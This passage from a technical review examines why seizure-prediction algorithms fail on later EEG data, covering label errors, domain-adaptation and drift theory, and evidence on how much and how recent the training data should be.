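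Wrong labels can also make different algorithms miss the same clips. If a patient's brain changes only 20 minutes before a seizure, the first four of the six preictal clips will look interictal to any algorithm. Müller and colleagues recommend changing the labels by replacing the fixed preictal period with a proictal state.

The most direct evidence comes from subclinical seizures, which are visible in the EEG but cause no obvious symptoms. In the 2006 study, Schelter and colleagues found that a subclinical seizure occurred within about half an hour after 14 of the similarity index's 141 false alarms and 20 of phase coherence's 118. They did not report how often a subclinical seizure follows a randomly chosen moment, so some of these could be coincidences.

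Feldwisch-Drentrup, Ihle and colleagues (2011), in *Anticipating the unobserved*, ran a stronger test using phase coherence in 21 patients who had 3,341 subclinical and 413 clinical seizures. In nine patients, a significant number of the false alarms preceded subclinical seizures. Wrong labels therefore explain some false alarms in some patients. However, the link was not significant in the other 12, and the patients were unusually suitable for the test.

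A high-risk period is harder to confirm when no seizure of any kind follows. Müller and colleagues suggest stimulating the brain with electrical or magnetic pulses to measure its excitability, which could provide a label that does not depend on whether a seizure occurs.

*Comparison between epileptic seizure prediction and forecasting based on machine learning* (Costa, Teixeira and Pinto, 2024) applied the probabilistic view to scalp recordings from 40 patients. The same classifiers produced either alarms or a continuous display of low, moderate or high risk. With the simplest classifier, sensitivity rose from 13% for alarms to 28% for the risk display, and the number of patients with better-than-chance sensitivity rose from 5 to 15. The largest relative increase in sensitivity for any classifier was 146%.

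The two scoring rules differ, so these figures do not show that a proictal state exists. The alarm system goes silent for a fixed period after each alarm, while the risk display can stay high and so has more chances to be high when a seizure occurs. Costa and colleagues also compared the simplest classifier's probabilities with randomly shuffled ones. The classifier averaged 0.01 on a scale where 0 means no improvement over the shuffled probabilities and 1 means perfect forecasts.

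### Too few seizures and unfamiliar ones

The clearest shared failures in the Dresden data are false alarms, which both networks gave for eight hours on one day in Patient A and for three hours one night in Patient E. Seizure types that never occurred during training can't explain these false alarms. They could explain missed seizures, since any algorithm would be likely to miss a type it wasn't trained on, and Reuben and colleagues suggest training a separate model for each type.

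Shared overfitting can explain both kinds of error. The networks learned from the same few seizures, and Patient E had only seven preictal training clips. If those clips happened to come from light sleep, both networks could learn its signs and give a warning whenever it returned, even if nothing about the patient changed between training and testing.

Müller and colleagues always gave both networks the same training data, so the shared failures may come from the choice of training seizures or from the test hours themselves. Researchers could separate these explanations by training each network twice, on different seizures from the same months. If both copies still failed on the same test hours, the cause would be the signal or the labels in those hours, whereas if the errors moved to other hours, the cause would be the choice of training seizures.

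If the drift is in one direction, errors should also become more common as the test data get further from the training period. The contest data had no timestamps, so no one could check this there, and the hospital recordings cover only a few days of testing.

Yang and colleagues provide better evidence for drift. In the dog they studied, adding interictal clips from later months improved warnings of later seizures. An unfamiliar type of seizure would not explain why these clips helped. The researchers note that earlier work on seizure prediction had looked for change only in seizures and their precursors, not in the periods between them. Their result shows that drift can cause errors in one animal, but not that it caused the shared errors in the twelve individuals.

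### Whether better algorithms could still raise the ceiling

*Joining the benefits* (Feldwisch-Drentrup, Schelter and colleagues, 2010) tested two methods, the similarity index and phase coherence, on 1,456 hours of recording from eight patients. With at most 0.15 false alarms per hour, each method alone caught about 25% of seizures on average. When an alarm required both methods to respond within 30 minutes, sensitivity rose to 43%, and it improved in all eight patients. This rule discarded false alarms that only one method raised, so the researchers could make each method more sensitive without exceeding the limit. If the two methods' false alarms had always coincided, the rule would not have removed any.

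The researchers tuned the thresholds on the same data they used for scoring, and the combination had an extra threshold to tune. The combination did significantly better than a random predictor with the same freedom to tune in four of the eight patients. Each method also used only one electrode or one pair, which left much more room for improvement than in the Dresden networks, which used many electrodes.

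The Dresden networks have a limitation in common: they judge each stretch of signal separately, without considering what came before. Acharya, Conrad and colleagues (2025), in *Multiscale predictive modeling robustly improves the accuracy of pseudo-prospective seizure forecasting*, argue that this is true of seizure-prediction algorithms in general and wastes information. They took six existing models and left their features and classifiers unchanged, but added two steps:

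1. A feature model h predicts each feature s minutes ahead from its own recent values: x̂(t + s) = h(x(t), x(t − 1), …). The existing classifier f then estimates the risk from the predicted features, as f(x̂(t + s)).
2. A risk model takes the last 15 minutes of risk estimates and produces a revised one, so that a steady rise can count for more than a brief spike.

Features can be predicted only if they follow some pattern over time. A linear model predicted 35% of the features ten minutes ahead better than a constant average did. The classifiers tended to rely most on the features that were easiest to predict.

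The researchers scored each version by the area under the curve of sensitivity against time in warning. The feature model raised this score by an average of 28% across five patients and six models, and the option of using both steps brought the average gain to 51%. If these gains are real, algorithms that treat each clip separately can share a performance limit that is not due to the data.

However, the existing models started close to chance on continuous hospital recordings, although such models often have an ROC AUC of 0.8 or more on selected clips. Their median score rose from about 0.35 to about 0.5 after the additions, but chance on this measure is between about 0.3 and 0.4 because each warning lasts 30 minutes. An improvement from near chance is weak evidence about whether algorithms that already perform well could do better.

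Choosing versions by their test scores also inflated the result. For each patient and model, Acharya and colleagues compared 12 versions, including the original, and chose the one that scored best on the test data. One of the 11 new versions came out ahead in 29 of the 30 comparisons, but if all 12 were equally good, this would happen by luck in 11 of every 12 comparisons, or about 27 or 28 of the 30.

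Luck explains the size of the gain less easily, but it could account for a good part of it. If the original version scored 0.35 and random differences between versions had a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 11 equally good alternatives would score about 0.43 on average, an apparent gain of 23%.

The five patients had only 10 to 13 lead seizures each, in recordings of 6 to 14 days. The researchers also trained on one or two randomly chosen later seizures, so some of the training data came after some of the test data. They expect the method to score higher on recordings from long-term implants, because hospital recordings contain few seizures and those seizures probably vary more than usual, but they have not yet tested this.

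## Why past data alone cannot guarantee later performance

The third step of the argument by Müller and colleagues does not depend on how their two networks performed. It concerns any algorithm that learns only from earlier recordings. In full, the reasoning is:

1. The later period has a different distribution from the training period.
2. The training recordings do not show what the difference will be.
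3. An algorithm with no other information cannot correct for the difference.
4. Its performance on the later period is therefore "intrinsically limited".

The second premise is not always true. Three months of data from a patient with a 28-day cycle, for example, give a fair idea of the fourth month. Even where the premise is true, the conclusion could mean that no algorithm can guarantee good performance on later data, that every algorithm will do badly, or that one particular set of recordings limits performance and other recordings might allow better results. Müller and colleagues seem to mean the last of these, because they expect the problems to persist for "the present data, regardless of the method applied". They also cite the low number of seizures as a reason, although having few seizures would limit a model even if the signal never changed. Learning theory firmly supports the claim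 that no algorithm can guarantee good performance on later data, but not the claim that every algorithm will do badly.

### Two futures with the same past

Suppose a patient's brain stays in states A and B throughout the training period and later enters a new state, C. Clips from state C might be preictal when their line length is high, or instead when it is low. The recordings made before state C would be identical in either case.

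Any label a model gives a clip from state C is right in one world and wrong in the other. If the model's error rate on state C is 30% in world 1, it is 70% in world 2, and the two rates always average 50%. If state C fills 40% of the later period, the average error over the two worlds is at least 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, even if the model makes no mistakes in states A and B, so the error is 20% or more in at least one world.

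Neither a better algorithm nor ten more years of recordings from states A and B would change this. Unlabelled recordings from state C could show that the state is new, but they could not show which world the patient is in if half the clips have high line length in both worlds. The device could then withhold its forecast, as NeuroVista's did with its white light, but the patient would have no useful warning 40% of the time.

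Real preictal clips are rare, so the ROC AUC is a more realistic measure than the error rate. If world 2 swaps world 1's distributions of preictal and interictal clips within state C, a model with an ROC AUC of 0.8 on state C in world 1 scores 0.2 in world 2. Its average over the two worlds is 0.5, the same as chance.

The 20% figure comes from weighting both worlds equally. If high line length preceded seizures in states A and B, an engineer might consider world 1 nine times as likely as world 2. Labelling state C in the same way as A and B would then give an expected error of 0.4 × 0.1 = 4%. This choice is reasonable, but it depends on the belief that state C resembles A and B, and the engineer cannot test that belief with recordings from A and B alone.

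The example also assumes that the training data missed a common state completely. This would almost never happen if the clips were drawn independently from a fixed distribution. If a state is absent from 1,000 such clips, the engineer can be 95% confident that it occurs less than 0.3% of the time. A week of recording contains about 1,000 ten-minute clips, but they may all come from one meta-state, so they don't justify the same confidence about the following month.

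### A bound on the later error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derive an upper bound on a model's error after the distribution changes. Let S be the training period, T the later period, and H the set of rules that an algorithm can choose from, such as all thresholds on one feature. For every rule h in H,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

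Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the rule's expected error rates in the two periods. The distance d(S, T) is twice the largest difference between the periods in how often any two rules from H disagree on clips. The last term, λ, is the lowest ε_S + ε_T that any single rule in H achieves.

Engineers can estimate the first term from labelled training data alone. They can estimate the distance using only unlabelled recordings from both periods, and can approximate a related distance by training a classifier to tell early clips from late ones. Estimating λ requires labels from the later period, which engineers do not have before deployment.

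The single-feature example used earlier for states A and B (averages of 0 and 2 in training, threshold at 1) shows how loose the bound can be. With equal numbers of both labels, the figures for two possible changes are:

| Later change | Training error | ½ d(S, T) | λ | Upper bound | Actual later error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both averages rise by 2 (state B) | 16% | 48% | 52% | 116% | 42% |
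| Only the interictal average changes, falling by 2 | 16% | 34% | 22% | 72% | 8% |

A bound of 116% does not rule out any error rate, because none can exceed 100%. In the second row, the bound is 72%, but the actual error is half the training error. A high upper bound therefore does not show that a model will fail. The bound is useful when the distance and λ are both small, because the later error then cannot be much higher than the training error.

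These figures also assume exact knowledge of both distributions. With 1,000 unlabelled clips from each period and 95% confidence, the version for finite samples adds about 55 percentage points for this simple set of rules. It also assumes that the clips are independent, which neighbouring EEG clips are not.

Giving the model an input that identifies the state reduces λ from 52% to 32%, because the model can then use a different threshold for each state. But if all the training data come from state A and all the later data from state B, the same input raises the distance term to 100%, because two rules can now agree on every clip from A and disagree on every clip from B. The model can now represent the correct rule for both states, but the training data do not determine the rule for state B.

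### Which assumptions are enough

An algorithm might do better than the bound suggests if it also used unlabelled recordings from the later period. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, tested this idea with three assumptions:

- The distance between the periods is small.
- Some rule in H has a low error in both periods, so λ is small.
- The labelling, P(y | x), is unchanged, as in covariate shift.

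The bound implies that a small distance and a small λ are enough together, but unchanged labelling with only one of them is not enough. For either of these insufficient pairs, and for any algorithm and any amount of data, Ben-David and colleagues construct a case that meets both assumptions but gives the algorithm at least a 50% chance of getting half or more of the later clips wrong.

Their construction for a small distance uses the same idea as the two futures. Suppose the training clips are all interictal and have feature values such as 0.001, 0.003 and 0.005, while the later clips have values such as 0.002, 0.004 and 0.006. Any interval contains almost the same share of both sets, so the distance is close to zero. No value occurs in both periods, so the labelling counts as unchanged whether the later clips are all interictal or all preictal. The algorithm receives the same data in both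 cases, so its two error rates add up to 100%.

Suppose λ is small, so some rule classifies both the earlier and later clips well, but the later clips fall in a region where the training data are sparse. One rule fits the training data and labels that region interictal, and another fits almost as well and labels it preictal. Either could be the rule that works for both periods, and the algorithm cannot determine which from the training data.

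In real brains, unlike in the alternating values, a tiny change in band power should not turn a safe clip into a dangerous one, so clips with similar features should carry similar risks. This helps only if most later clips have a close match in the training data. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner) shows that even under very strong assumptions, the number of samples an algorithm needs grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) lists the assumptions as follows: the distance is zero, H contains a perfect rule for the later period, and every kind of input is at least half as common in training as it is later. The survey also gives a similar result for labellings that change only gradually between neighbouring inputs.

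Classifying one feature from each of an implant's 16 electrodes as high or low gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible combinations. A year contains only 52,560 ten-minute clips, so a year of data cannot include every combination. Many combinations will rarely occur because features from neighbouring electrodes are correlated, but seizure models also use many more than 16 features, which allows far more combinations.

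Ben-David and Urner also identify more encouraging settings, in which most of the samples can be unlabelled recordings from the later period, such as those a seizure-warning device collects continuously. In these settings, the need for labelled data returns to its usual level.

### Importance weighting

If the labelling is unchanged and the training data include every kind of clip that occurs later, an engineer can correct for differences in how common each kind is. The method, importance weighting, multiplies each training clip's error by

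w(x) = P_later(x) / P_training(x)

The weighted average error on the training data estimates the average error in the later period. For a patient whose sleep drops from eight hours a night to five, each sleep clip gets a weight of 0.63 and each waking clip 1.19. The weighting adds little variance to the estimate because both states are common in the training data.

Reweighting loses much more precision when a state was rare in training. Suppose a state fills 1% of the training period and 40% of the later one. Its clips get a weight of 40, and all others get 0.61. In a training week with 1,000 clips, the ten from this state have 40% of the total weight, and the estimate is only about as precise as one from 61 equally weighted clips. It is even less precise if the ten clips come from a single night. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes this problem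 of large variance. It also states that the method does not apply when the training data do not cover the later distribution, as is typical in problems with many inputs.

Importance weighting can also make predictions worse if the labelling has changed. In a pair of examples by Ben-David and colleagues, a feature's training values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With their free parameter set to 0.1, clips are preictal below 0.7, interictal from 0.7 to 0.9, and preictal again above 0.9. The algorithm must choose one threshold and call everything below it preictal. Without weights, the best threshold is 0.7, which misclassifies only the top 10% of clips.

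All the later clips lie above 0.9, so weighting moves the threshold up to 1. The algorithm has the same data whether those clips are still preictal or have become interictal, but weighting cuts the later error from 100% to 0% in the first case and raises it from 0% to 100% in the second.

Weighting would make no difference in the move from state A to state B. The point of equal risk in the training data is at a value of 1, and the threshold stays there whatever weights the engineer uses, although the correct threshold in state B is 3.

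Another approach is to train a network on features that hide which period a clip comes from. This makes the two periods look more alike, but it cannot create labels where the training data contain no information, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, points out.

For EEG, it is plausible that the relationship between inputs and labels stays the same when known states such as sleep and waking become more or less common and the model's inputs identify the state. This is much less plausible in the months after implantation, when the meaning of a given line length changes.

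### A limit on the speed of drift

A second option is to assume that the distribution changes slowly. Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, point out that if the correct answer can switch at random between always "yes" and always "no", no algorithm will be right more than half the time. They therefore assume that the correct rule changes on at most a fraction Δ of inputs from one example to the next. Their algorithm predicts each label using the rule that made the fewest mistakes on a window of recent examples, then learns the true label.

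Ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor, this keeps the error below ε if the drift rate Δ is at most ε²/d. Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the set of rules is by the largest number of examples they can label in every possible way. For linear rules, Helmbold and Long prove that no algorithm can tolerate much faster drift.

Standard learning guarantees assume that the distribution of the inputs stays fixed. Bartlett (1992), in *Learning with a Slowly Changing Distribution*, lets it change and finds that his upper bound on the error falls at first, then settles at a level that depends on the speed of the drift. If inputs and labels can both drift, the tolerable speed is only about ε³/d, according to *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions*. Here ε is the allowed error above that of the best model in the class, and d is the VC dimension of the class,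 a measure of its complexity.

These two papers count any change in the distribution, including changes that don't affect the error of any rule in H. *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, by Mohri and Muñoz Medina, counts only the discrepancy, which is the largest change in expected error for any rule in H. Its bound on the extra error over the best current rule is of order (dΔ)^(1/3). This bound does not shrink to zero as the recording gets longer, and the drift must be eight times slower to halve it. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2026), which studies linear rules with noisy labels, has the same cube root in its bound.

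A linear rule that uses one feature from each of 16 electrodes has VC dimension d = 17. To keep the extra error to 10 percentage points, Δ would have to be about 0.1³/17, or 0.00006 per clip. At 144 clips a day, this would require that no rule's error rate change by more than about 0.8 percentage points a day. The constants left out of this calculation would probably make the limit stricter.

The slow settling of the signal after implantation might stay within such a limit, but the changes caused by falling asleep or losing an electrode would not. In *Learning changing concepts by exploiting the structure of change*, Bartlett, Ben-David and Kulkarni also consider rare changes of any size, which would fit an electrode failure better.

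The theory also requires a true label after every example. A device that detects seizures reliably can label most clips within hours, but few of them will be preictal. The algorithm would therefore adapt quickly to changes in the interictal signal, but much more slowly to changes in the signs of an approaching seizure.

### States that return

The bounds for slow drift treat old data as less relevant than recent data. If the brain returns to earlier states, a recording from last year may be more useful than one from last week. In *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series*, Kuznetsov and Mohri (2018) allow for this by giving each past moment t a weight q_t. They also drop the assumption that examples are independent. They define the discrepancy as the largest gap, over all rules, between the expected error at the next moment and the weighted average of the expected errors at past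 moments.

In one example, a process moves around a ring of states, and the chance of stepping left or right depends on the current state. The discrepancy is generally above zero if all past moments have equal weight, but it falls to zero if only the moments when the process was in its present state count. Those older data are then as useful as new data.

Kuznetsov and Mohri can estimate the discrepancy from data only under further assumptions, which they call mild. Some assumption is unavoidable because the definition of the discrepancy includes the expected error at a future time. The example also treats the current state as known, whereas a device has to infer a meta-state from the signal.

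In *Data Reuse in Non-Stationary Learning*, Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi (2026) study the case where the states are hidden. Their algorithm tracks an average that jumps between M values, one for each state, with S jumps over T noisy observations. An algorithm that starts again after every jump accumulates a total error of order √(ST). If it could recognise each returning state perfectly and reuse all the old data from that state, the total error would fall to order √(MT). With 4 states and 64 jumps, that is about a quarter of the error.

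Gafni and colleagues prove that an algorithm that does not know the states or jumps in advance can nearly match perfect reuse, but only if S is at most about √T. The algorithm takes time to detect each jump and can miss short visits to a state. The stored data for one state then contain observations from another, and each reuse repeats the resulting error. Their algorithm therefore limits the influence of each old block of data. In their simulations, moderate reuse worked better than very little or a great deal.

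A year of ten-minute clips gives √T ≈ 229. Ignoring constants, a few changes of meta-state a year are well within this limit, but falling asleep and waking up every day makes 730, which exceeds it. Sleep is less of a problem than this suggests, because the clock and the signal itself can identify it. A more serious problem is that each observation in this theory is a noisy measurement of the quantity to be predicted, whereas an EEG clip may identify the state but does not show what precedes a seizure in that state.

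The evidence that meta-states return is mixed. In one of the two dogs that Yang and colleagues studied, the first three periods of the recording resembled the last three, despite a gap of about ten months. Adding training data from the period in between, when the dog was in a different state, lowered the scores on the later periods. The other dog's eight periods fell into four successive groups, and none of the groups returned within 476 days. In people, interictal spikes follow daily and multi-day cycles and earlier seizure pathways return, which supports recurrence on shorter timescales.

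### Features with a stable link to the label

In *WOODS*, a collection of time-series benchmarks, Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) describe methods that assume some features keep the same relation to the label while everything else changes. These methods aim for the model with the best worst-case performance across all possible test conditions. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues note that if those conditions were unrestricted, the best model would be random guessing.

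In one artificial dataset, the signals contain a high frequency that matches the label 75% of the time under all conditions, and a low frequency that matches it 80% or 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test. Ordinary training favours the low frequency, and accuracy dropped from 74.5% under the training conditions to 9.8% in the test. A model that used only the high frequency would be right 75% of the time in both.

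That stability reduces accuracy before the change, when the low frequency was the better predictor, with an average match of 85%. A seizure model that ignored everything that varies could lose the time of day, which improved some forecasts in the second contest. The training data also did not show that the low frequency was unreliable, because it matched the label well under both training conditions.

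Gagnon-Audet and colleagues also measured the loss on three real EEG datasets:

| Task | What changed | Accuracy, same conditions | Accuracy, new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep staging | Recording machine | 75.1% | 62.8% |
| Sleep staging | Age group | 72.5% | 67.3% |
| Recognising imagined movements | Research group | 73.6% | 64.3% |

Accuracy stayed well above chance, so part of what the models learned carried over. But none of these changes occurred over time within one patient, and sleep stages produce much clearer patterns than an approaching seizure does. No preictal feature is known to remain stable across a patient's meta-states. Seizures can also follow different pathways in the same patient, which makes a single, unchanging warning sign less likely.

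### Whether the limit lies in the data or the assumptions

Recordings from states A and B do not determine the labels in a later state C, so no algorithm can infer those labels from those recordings alone. How much this matters depends on what the engineer can justifiably assume about the later period. Even a guarantee for a stationary signal depends on the assumption that the distribution will stay the same, which past recordings cannot prove.

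For EEG, the most plausible assumption overall is that earlier states return, especially for sleep and multi-day cycles. Slow drift better fits the months after implantation. A model that relies on either assumption can still fail when a new state first appears or when the meaning of the signal suddenly changes.

The third step is therefore correct if "intrinsically limited" means that past data alone cannot guarantee good performance later. Later performance may still be good. In Yang and colleagues' alarm test, the results for the last period of the 476-day recording were unexpectedly good, although no earlier period belonged to the same group. The theory also does not predict the ceiling that Müller and colleagues describe, because it gives no figure for how well a model will do on a particular patient.

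## Whether more training data closes the gap

Müller and colleagues proposed more training data as one way to overcome the limit. An engineer can get more data by cutting more clips from the same months, adding older recordings, or adding the newest ones. These options affect different parts of the error, and adding older recordings can make a model worse.

### Where the extra data come from

If a new ten-minute clip starts every minute, the hour before a seizure yields 51 clips instead of six. All 51 still precede the same seizure, so their effective sample size (the number of independent clips that would carry as much information) is far below 51. Denser sampling can reduce overfitting a little, but it adds no information about any other month. In the earlier example, removing all 11 points of overfitting would leave the 10-point temporal gap unchanged.

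Training data that goes further back contains more seizures as well as more clips, so it reduces overfitting further. It narrows the temporal gap only if the brain returns to earlier states. Otherwise, the older data can bias the model towards patterns that no longer occur.

Training on the newest recordings shortens the time between the training data and the model's use. But a patient with two seizures a month provides only 12 separate preictal clips in six months. This is too few to train on alone, so the engineer has to add older data and decide how far back to go.

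### The best window under steady drift

If the signal drifts steadily in one direction, a short calculation gives the best length of training history. Suppose the engineer trains a model on the last n months of data. The model's extra error compared with the best possible model for the present, E(n), has two parts.

One part comes from having few examples. Random errors in an average shrink with the square root of the number of examples, so this part is a/√n, where a is its size with one month of data. The other part comes from drift. If every month of age adds the same mismatch, 2b, then clips from the last n months, which are n/2 months old on average, add a mismatch of bn. Together,

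E(n) = a/√n + bn

The error is lowest where the slope is zero:

−a/(2n^(3/2)) + b = 0, so n = (a/2b)^(2/3)

With the made-up values a = 0.30 and b = 0.01, the best window is 15^(2/3), or about 6 months:

| Months of history | Error from few examples | Error from drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 12 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
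| 24 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

Two years of data are hardly better than one month. But the curve is fairly flat near its lowest point, so any window from 3 to 12 months comes within about 0.025 of the best result. An engineer therefore needs only rough estimates of a and b.

With the best window length, the error is 3(a/2)^(2/3) b^(1/3). As in the bound by Mohri and Muñoz Medina, the error grows with the cube root of the drift rate, b. If the drift is eight times slower, the error halves and the best window becomes four times as long, about two years.

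The number of seizures matters too. A patient with a quarter as many seizures has twice the value of a. The best window then grows from 6 to nearly 10 months, which brings in older data, and the lowest achievable error still rises from 0.18 to 0.29.

If the model is deployed s months after its training data end, the training clips are n/2 + s months old on average, and the error becomes a/√n + bn + 2bs. Denser sampling lowers a slightly, a longer history raises n, and newer recordings lower s. With b = 0.01, each month of delay adds 2 percentage points of error, regardless of the window's length.

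### Why the formula fails when states return

In a 28-day cycle, recordings from four weeks ago match the present better than those from two weeks ago, which come from the opposite phase. The formula does not account for this because it assumes that older data always match less well.

Longer regimes cause a bigger problem. In the single-feature example from earlier, the interictal and preictal averages are 0 and 2 in state A, and 2 and 4 in state B. A patient spends four months in A, then four in B, and then returns to A. With equal numbers of both labels, a model trained on the last four months, which are all in B, sets its threshold at 3 and misclassifies 42% of the new clips. Training on all eight months moves the threshold to 2 and cuts the error to 26%. Training on only the first four months gives the lowest error, 16%, but any window that includes those months and ends today also includes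 the months in B.

The two dogs that Yang and colleagues studied show both patterns. Their recordings spanned 476 and 452 days, but gaps left 344 and 214 days of data. The first dog had 45 seizures and the second 84. Each dog's seizures fell into eight clusters, with less than 12 hours between seizures in a cluster and weeks or months between clusters. The researchers used the rolling split described earlier, with one cluster in each period. For every training set, they trained 100 small networks from different random starting weights and averaged their scores.

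A period's score was usually highest when the training data ended just before it. This favours recent data, as the formula does, but the second dog was a clear exception. Networks trained on data up to day 72 or day 95 did better on the periods after day 408 than networks trained on everything up to day 350 or day 408, although the earlier sets were smaller and at least ten months old. The larger sets included the different meta-state in between, which lowered the scores.

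In the first dog, as described earlier, adding interictal clips from later months raised the scores, while adding a similar number from other days did not. Extending the clips from day 85 to day 155 added up to 70 days and raised the precision-recall AUC by 0.04. Extending them further to day 175 added at most 20 days and raised it by another 0.10. The recording had a gap starting on day 155, and when it resumed, one component of the features was close to the values it would have in the later periods. A few weeks of data similar to the later periods therefore seem to have helped more than two months of less similar data. The added clips also required no new seizures, and an implanted device records interictal data all the time.

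The alarm settings also depended on the meta-state. The researchers tuned them on the period just after the training data, then measured how much time in warning the system needed to catch every seizure in later periods. It generally needed less time in warning when the later period belonged to the same group as the tuning period.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the composition of the training data matters rather than the amount, and that training only on data from the current meta-state would be best. Their evidence comes from two animals with eight clusters each. Averaging over 100 networks removes the effect of the random starting weights, but each period's score still depends on a single cluster, which could be unusual.

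The network's small size may also explain part of the harm from mixing meta-states, since its three hidden layers had only 16, 8 and 4 neurons. A larger network, or one with an input that identifies the meta-state, might learn a separate rule for each. The researchers expected deep networks to behave like theirs because the two kinds had performed similarly in earlier work, but they did not test deep networks on the dogs' data.

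Training only on the current meta-state also requires recognising it before the next seizures occur. The researchers suggest using changes in the interictal signal to do this.

### Ten patients and a moving training window

The largest test of a moving window in people used the NeuroVista recordings. *Epileptic Seizure Prediction Using Big Data and Deep Learning* (Kiral-Kornek, Roy and colleagues, 2018) analysed 16.29 years of iEEG from ten patients, containing 2,817 seizures. A deep network received the hour of the day and spectrograms of the signal, which are images of its power at each frequency over time. It learned to distinguish the 15 minutes before a seizure from all other seizure-free time.

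The researchers trained the first model for each patient on two months of data. After each additional month, they trained a new model and tested it on the following month. They found that non-stationarity harmed performance, so they excluded data older than "a certain number of months" from training. They also updated the alarm settings each month.

On average, the system predicted 69% of seizures and spent 27% of the time in warning. It beat chance in all ten patients. The table compares it with the original trial's algorithm. Improvement over chance, in percentage points, is an algorithm's sensitivity minus that of a random predictor with the same time in warning. Patients are numbered as in the trial, not as in the second contest.

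| Patient | Seizures | Sensitivity | Time in warning | Improvement over chance, deep network | Improvement over chance, trial's algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 12 | 42% | 2% | 40 | 97 |
| 2 | 32 | 74% | 11% | 64 | 69 |
| 15 | 77 | 59% | 37% | 24 | 30 |
| 1 | 151 | 65% | 21% | 45 | 60 |
| 9 | 204 | 83% | 43% | 41 | 6 |
| 3 | 368 | 71% | 53% | 18 | 16 |
| 11 | 464 | 78% | 18% | 60 | 24 |
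| 8 | 466 | 77% | 32% | 45 | 34 |
| 13 | 498 | 70% | 21% | 50 | 22 |
| 10 | 545 | 68% | 32% | 36 | 34 |

The trial's algorithm did better than the deep network in the four patients with the fewest seizures, and the deep network did better in the other six. Kiral-Kornek and colleagues see this as a sign that deep learning needs many examples, and they expect more data to improve performance in general. The pattern fits that view, but the comparison is uneven because the trial's figures come from between 3% and 35% of each patient's recorded days. Patient 14's figure of 97 is based on 12% of the recorded days, and this patient had 12 seizures in all.

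Across the ten patients, the deep network's improvement over chance was almost uncorrelated with the number of seizures (rank correlation 0.04). The network did best in Patient 2, who had 32 seizures, and worst in Patient 3, who had 368. This suggests that other differences between patients matter more than seizure count. However, such a small sample cannot rule out a benefit from more seizures, especially since monthly results vary widely when seizures are rare.

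The decision to drop old months of data is the study's most direct evidence on their value. However, the main article does not compare results with and without those months, so how much harm they did is unknown. Each monthly update also added new data and changed the alarm settings at the same time as it removed old data.

The harm may also come mainly from the first months after surgery. Kiral-Kornek and colleagues started training immediately, whereas an earlier study of the same recordings discarded the first 100 days to let the signal settle. Ung and colleagues found that most features levelled off around day 100. If the early months are the cause, an engineer could remove them once and keep everything recorded afterwards. Repeating the experiment with only data from after day 100 would show whether later data also becomes less useful as it ages.

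### How fast clinical records lose their value

Hospital records contain enough patients for researchers to vary the amount and age of training data separately. These data become outdated faster in some medical fields than in others. Schuessler and Fleming (2025), in *Diagnostic framework to validate clinical machine learning models locally*, describe cancer care as a field where medical practice, technology and patients all change quickly.

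For *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023) used six sources of medical data, including cancer registries, COVID-19 cases, intensive care records and chest X-rays. They used a rolling split and tested each model on all later periods. For each cut-off date, they compared three training sets:

- a window with the last four months or years
- the full history
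- a random sample of the full history, as large as the window

The random sample shows whether a difference comes from the amount of data or from its age. If training on the sample works as well as training on the full history, the extra records add little. If training on the window works better than training on the sample, recent records are more useful than average ones.

In a national COVID-19 dataset with 941,140 patients, the window gave the best predictions of death, however old the model was. The sample did as well as the full history, so there was plenty of data and only its age mattered. In a regional COVID-19 dataset with 35,293 patients, however, the full history beat both smaller sets, so the amount of data mattered more than its age. The formula for steady drift allows for both cases, because a is small in the national dataset and large in the regional one.

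The results from the cancer registries do not fit the formula. For breast and lung cancer, models trained on a window did clearly worse than the other two kinds once the models were 8 to 22 years old. The random sample was no larger than the window, so its advantage came from the mixture of periods.

Zhou and colleagues trace this to a set of codes for how far a tumour has spread, which the lung cancer registry introduced in 1988 and removed in 2003. Models trained only on the years in between relied on these codes and got much worse when they disappeared. Models also trained on earlier years could still use other information.

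Mixing periods helped in the registry but worsened predictions in the second dog. This may be because the registry's records show whether the codes are present, so a model can use them to distinguish the kinds of period. The dog's network may have had no equally clear sign of the meta-state.

How well performance held up over time also depended on the type of model. On colon cancer, lung cancer and the national COVID-19 data, neural networks and boosted decision trees (which combine many small trees) at first did better than logistic regression, a simple linear method. They fell behind it after about four years for the two cancers and seven months for COVID-19. A large dataset allows a more flexible model to be trained, but some of that model's advantage may be short-lived.

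Some clinical data lose their usefulness for training slowly. In *Predicting individual patient and hospital-level discharge using machine learning*, Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2024) predicted which patients in four Oxfordshire hospitals would leave within 24 hours. They kept the test year fixed and varied the amount and age of the training data separately. In one experiment, they trained on the 1 to 24 months just before the test year. In the other, they always trained on 12 months of data but moved the end date back by up to a year.

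| Change in training data | Relative change in ROC AUC, planned admissions | Relative change in ROC AUC, emergency admissions |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months instead of 1 | +8% | +5% |
| 24 months instead of 12 | +0.9% | +0.6% |
| 12 months ending a year earlier | about −1% | about −1% |

Performance had nearly levelled off after 12 months of data. A year's delay reduced it very little, but a sudden change reduced it more. When Wei and colleagues applied the original model to data from February 2021 to January 2022, after the COVID-19 pandemic had begun, the ROC AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.82 for emergency admissions but hardly changed for planned admissions.

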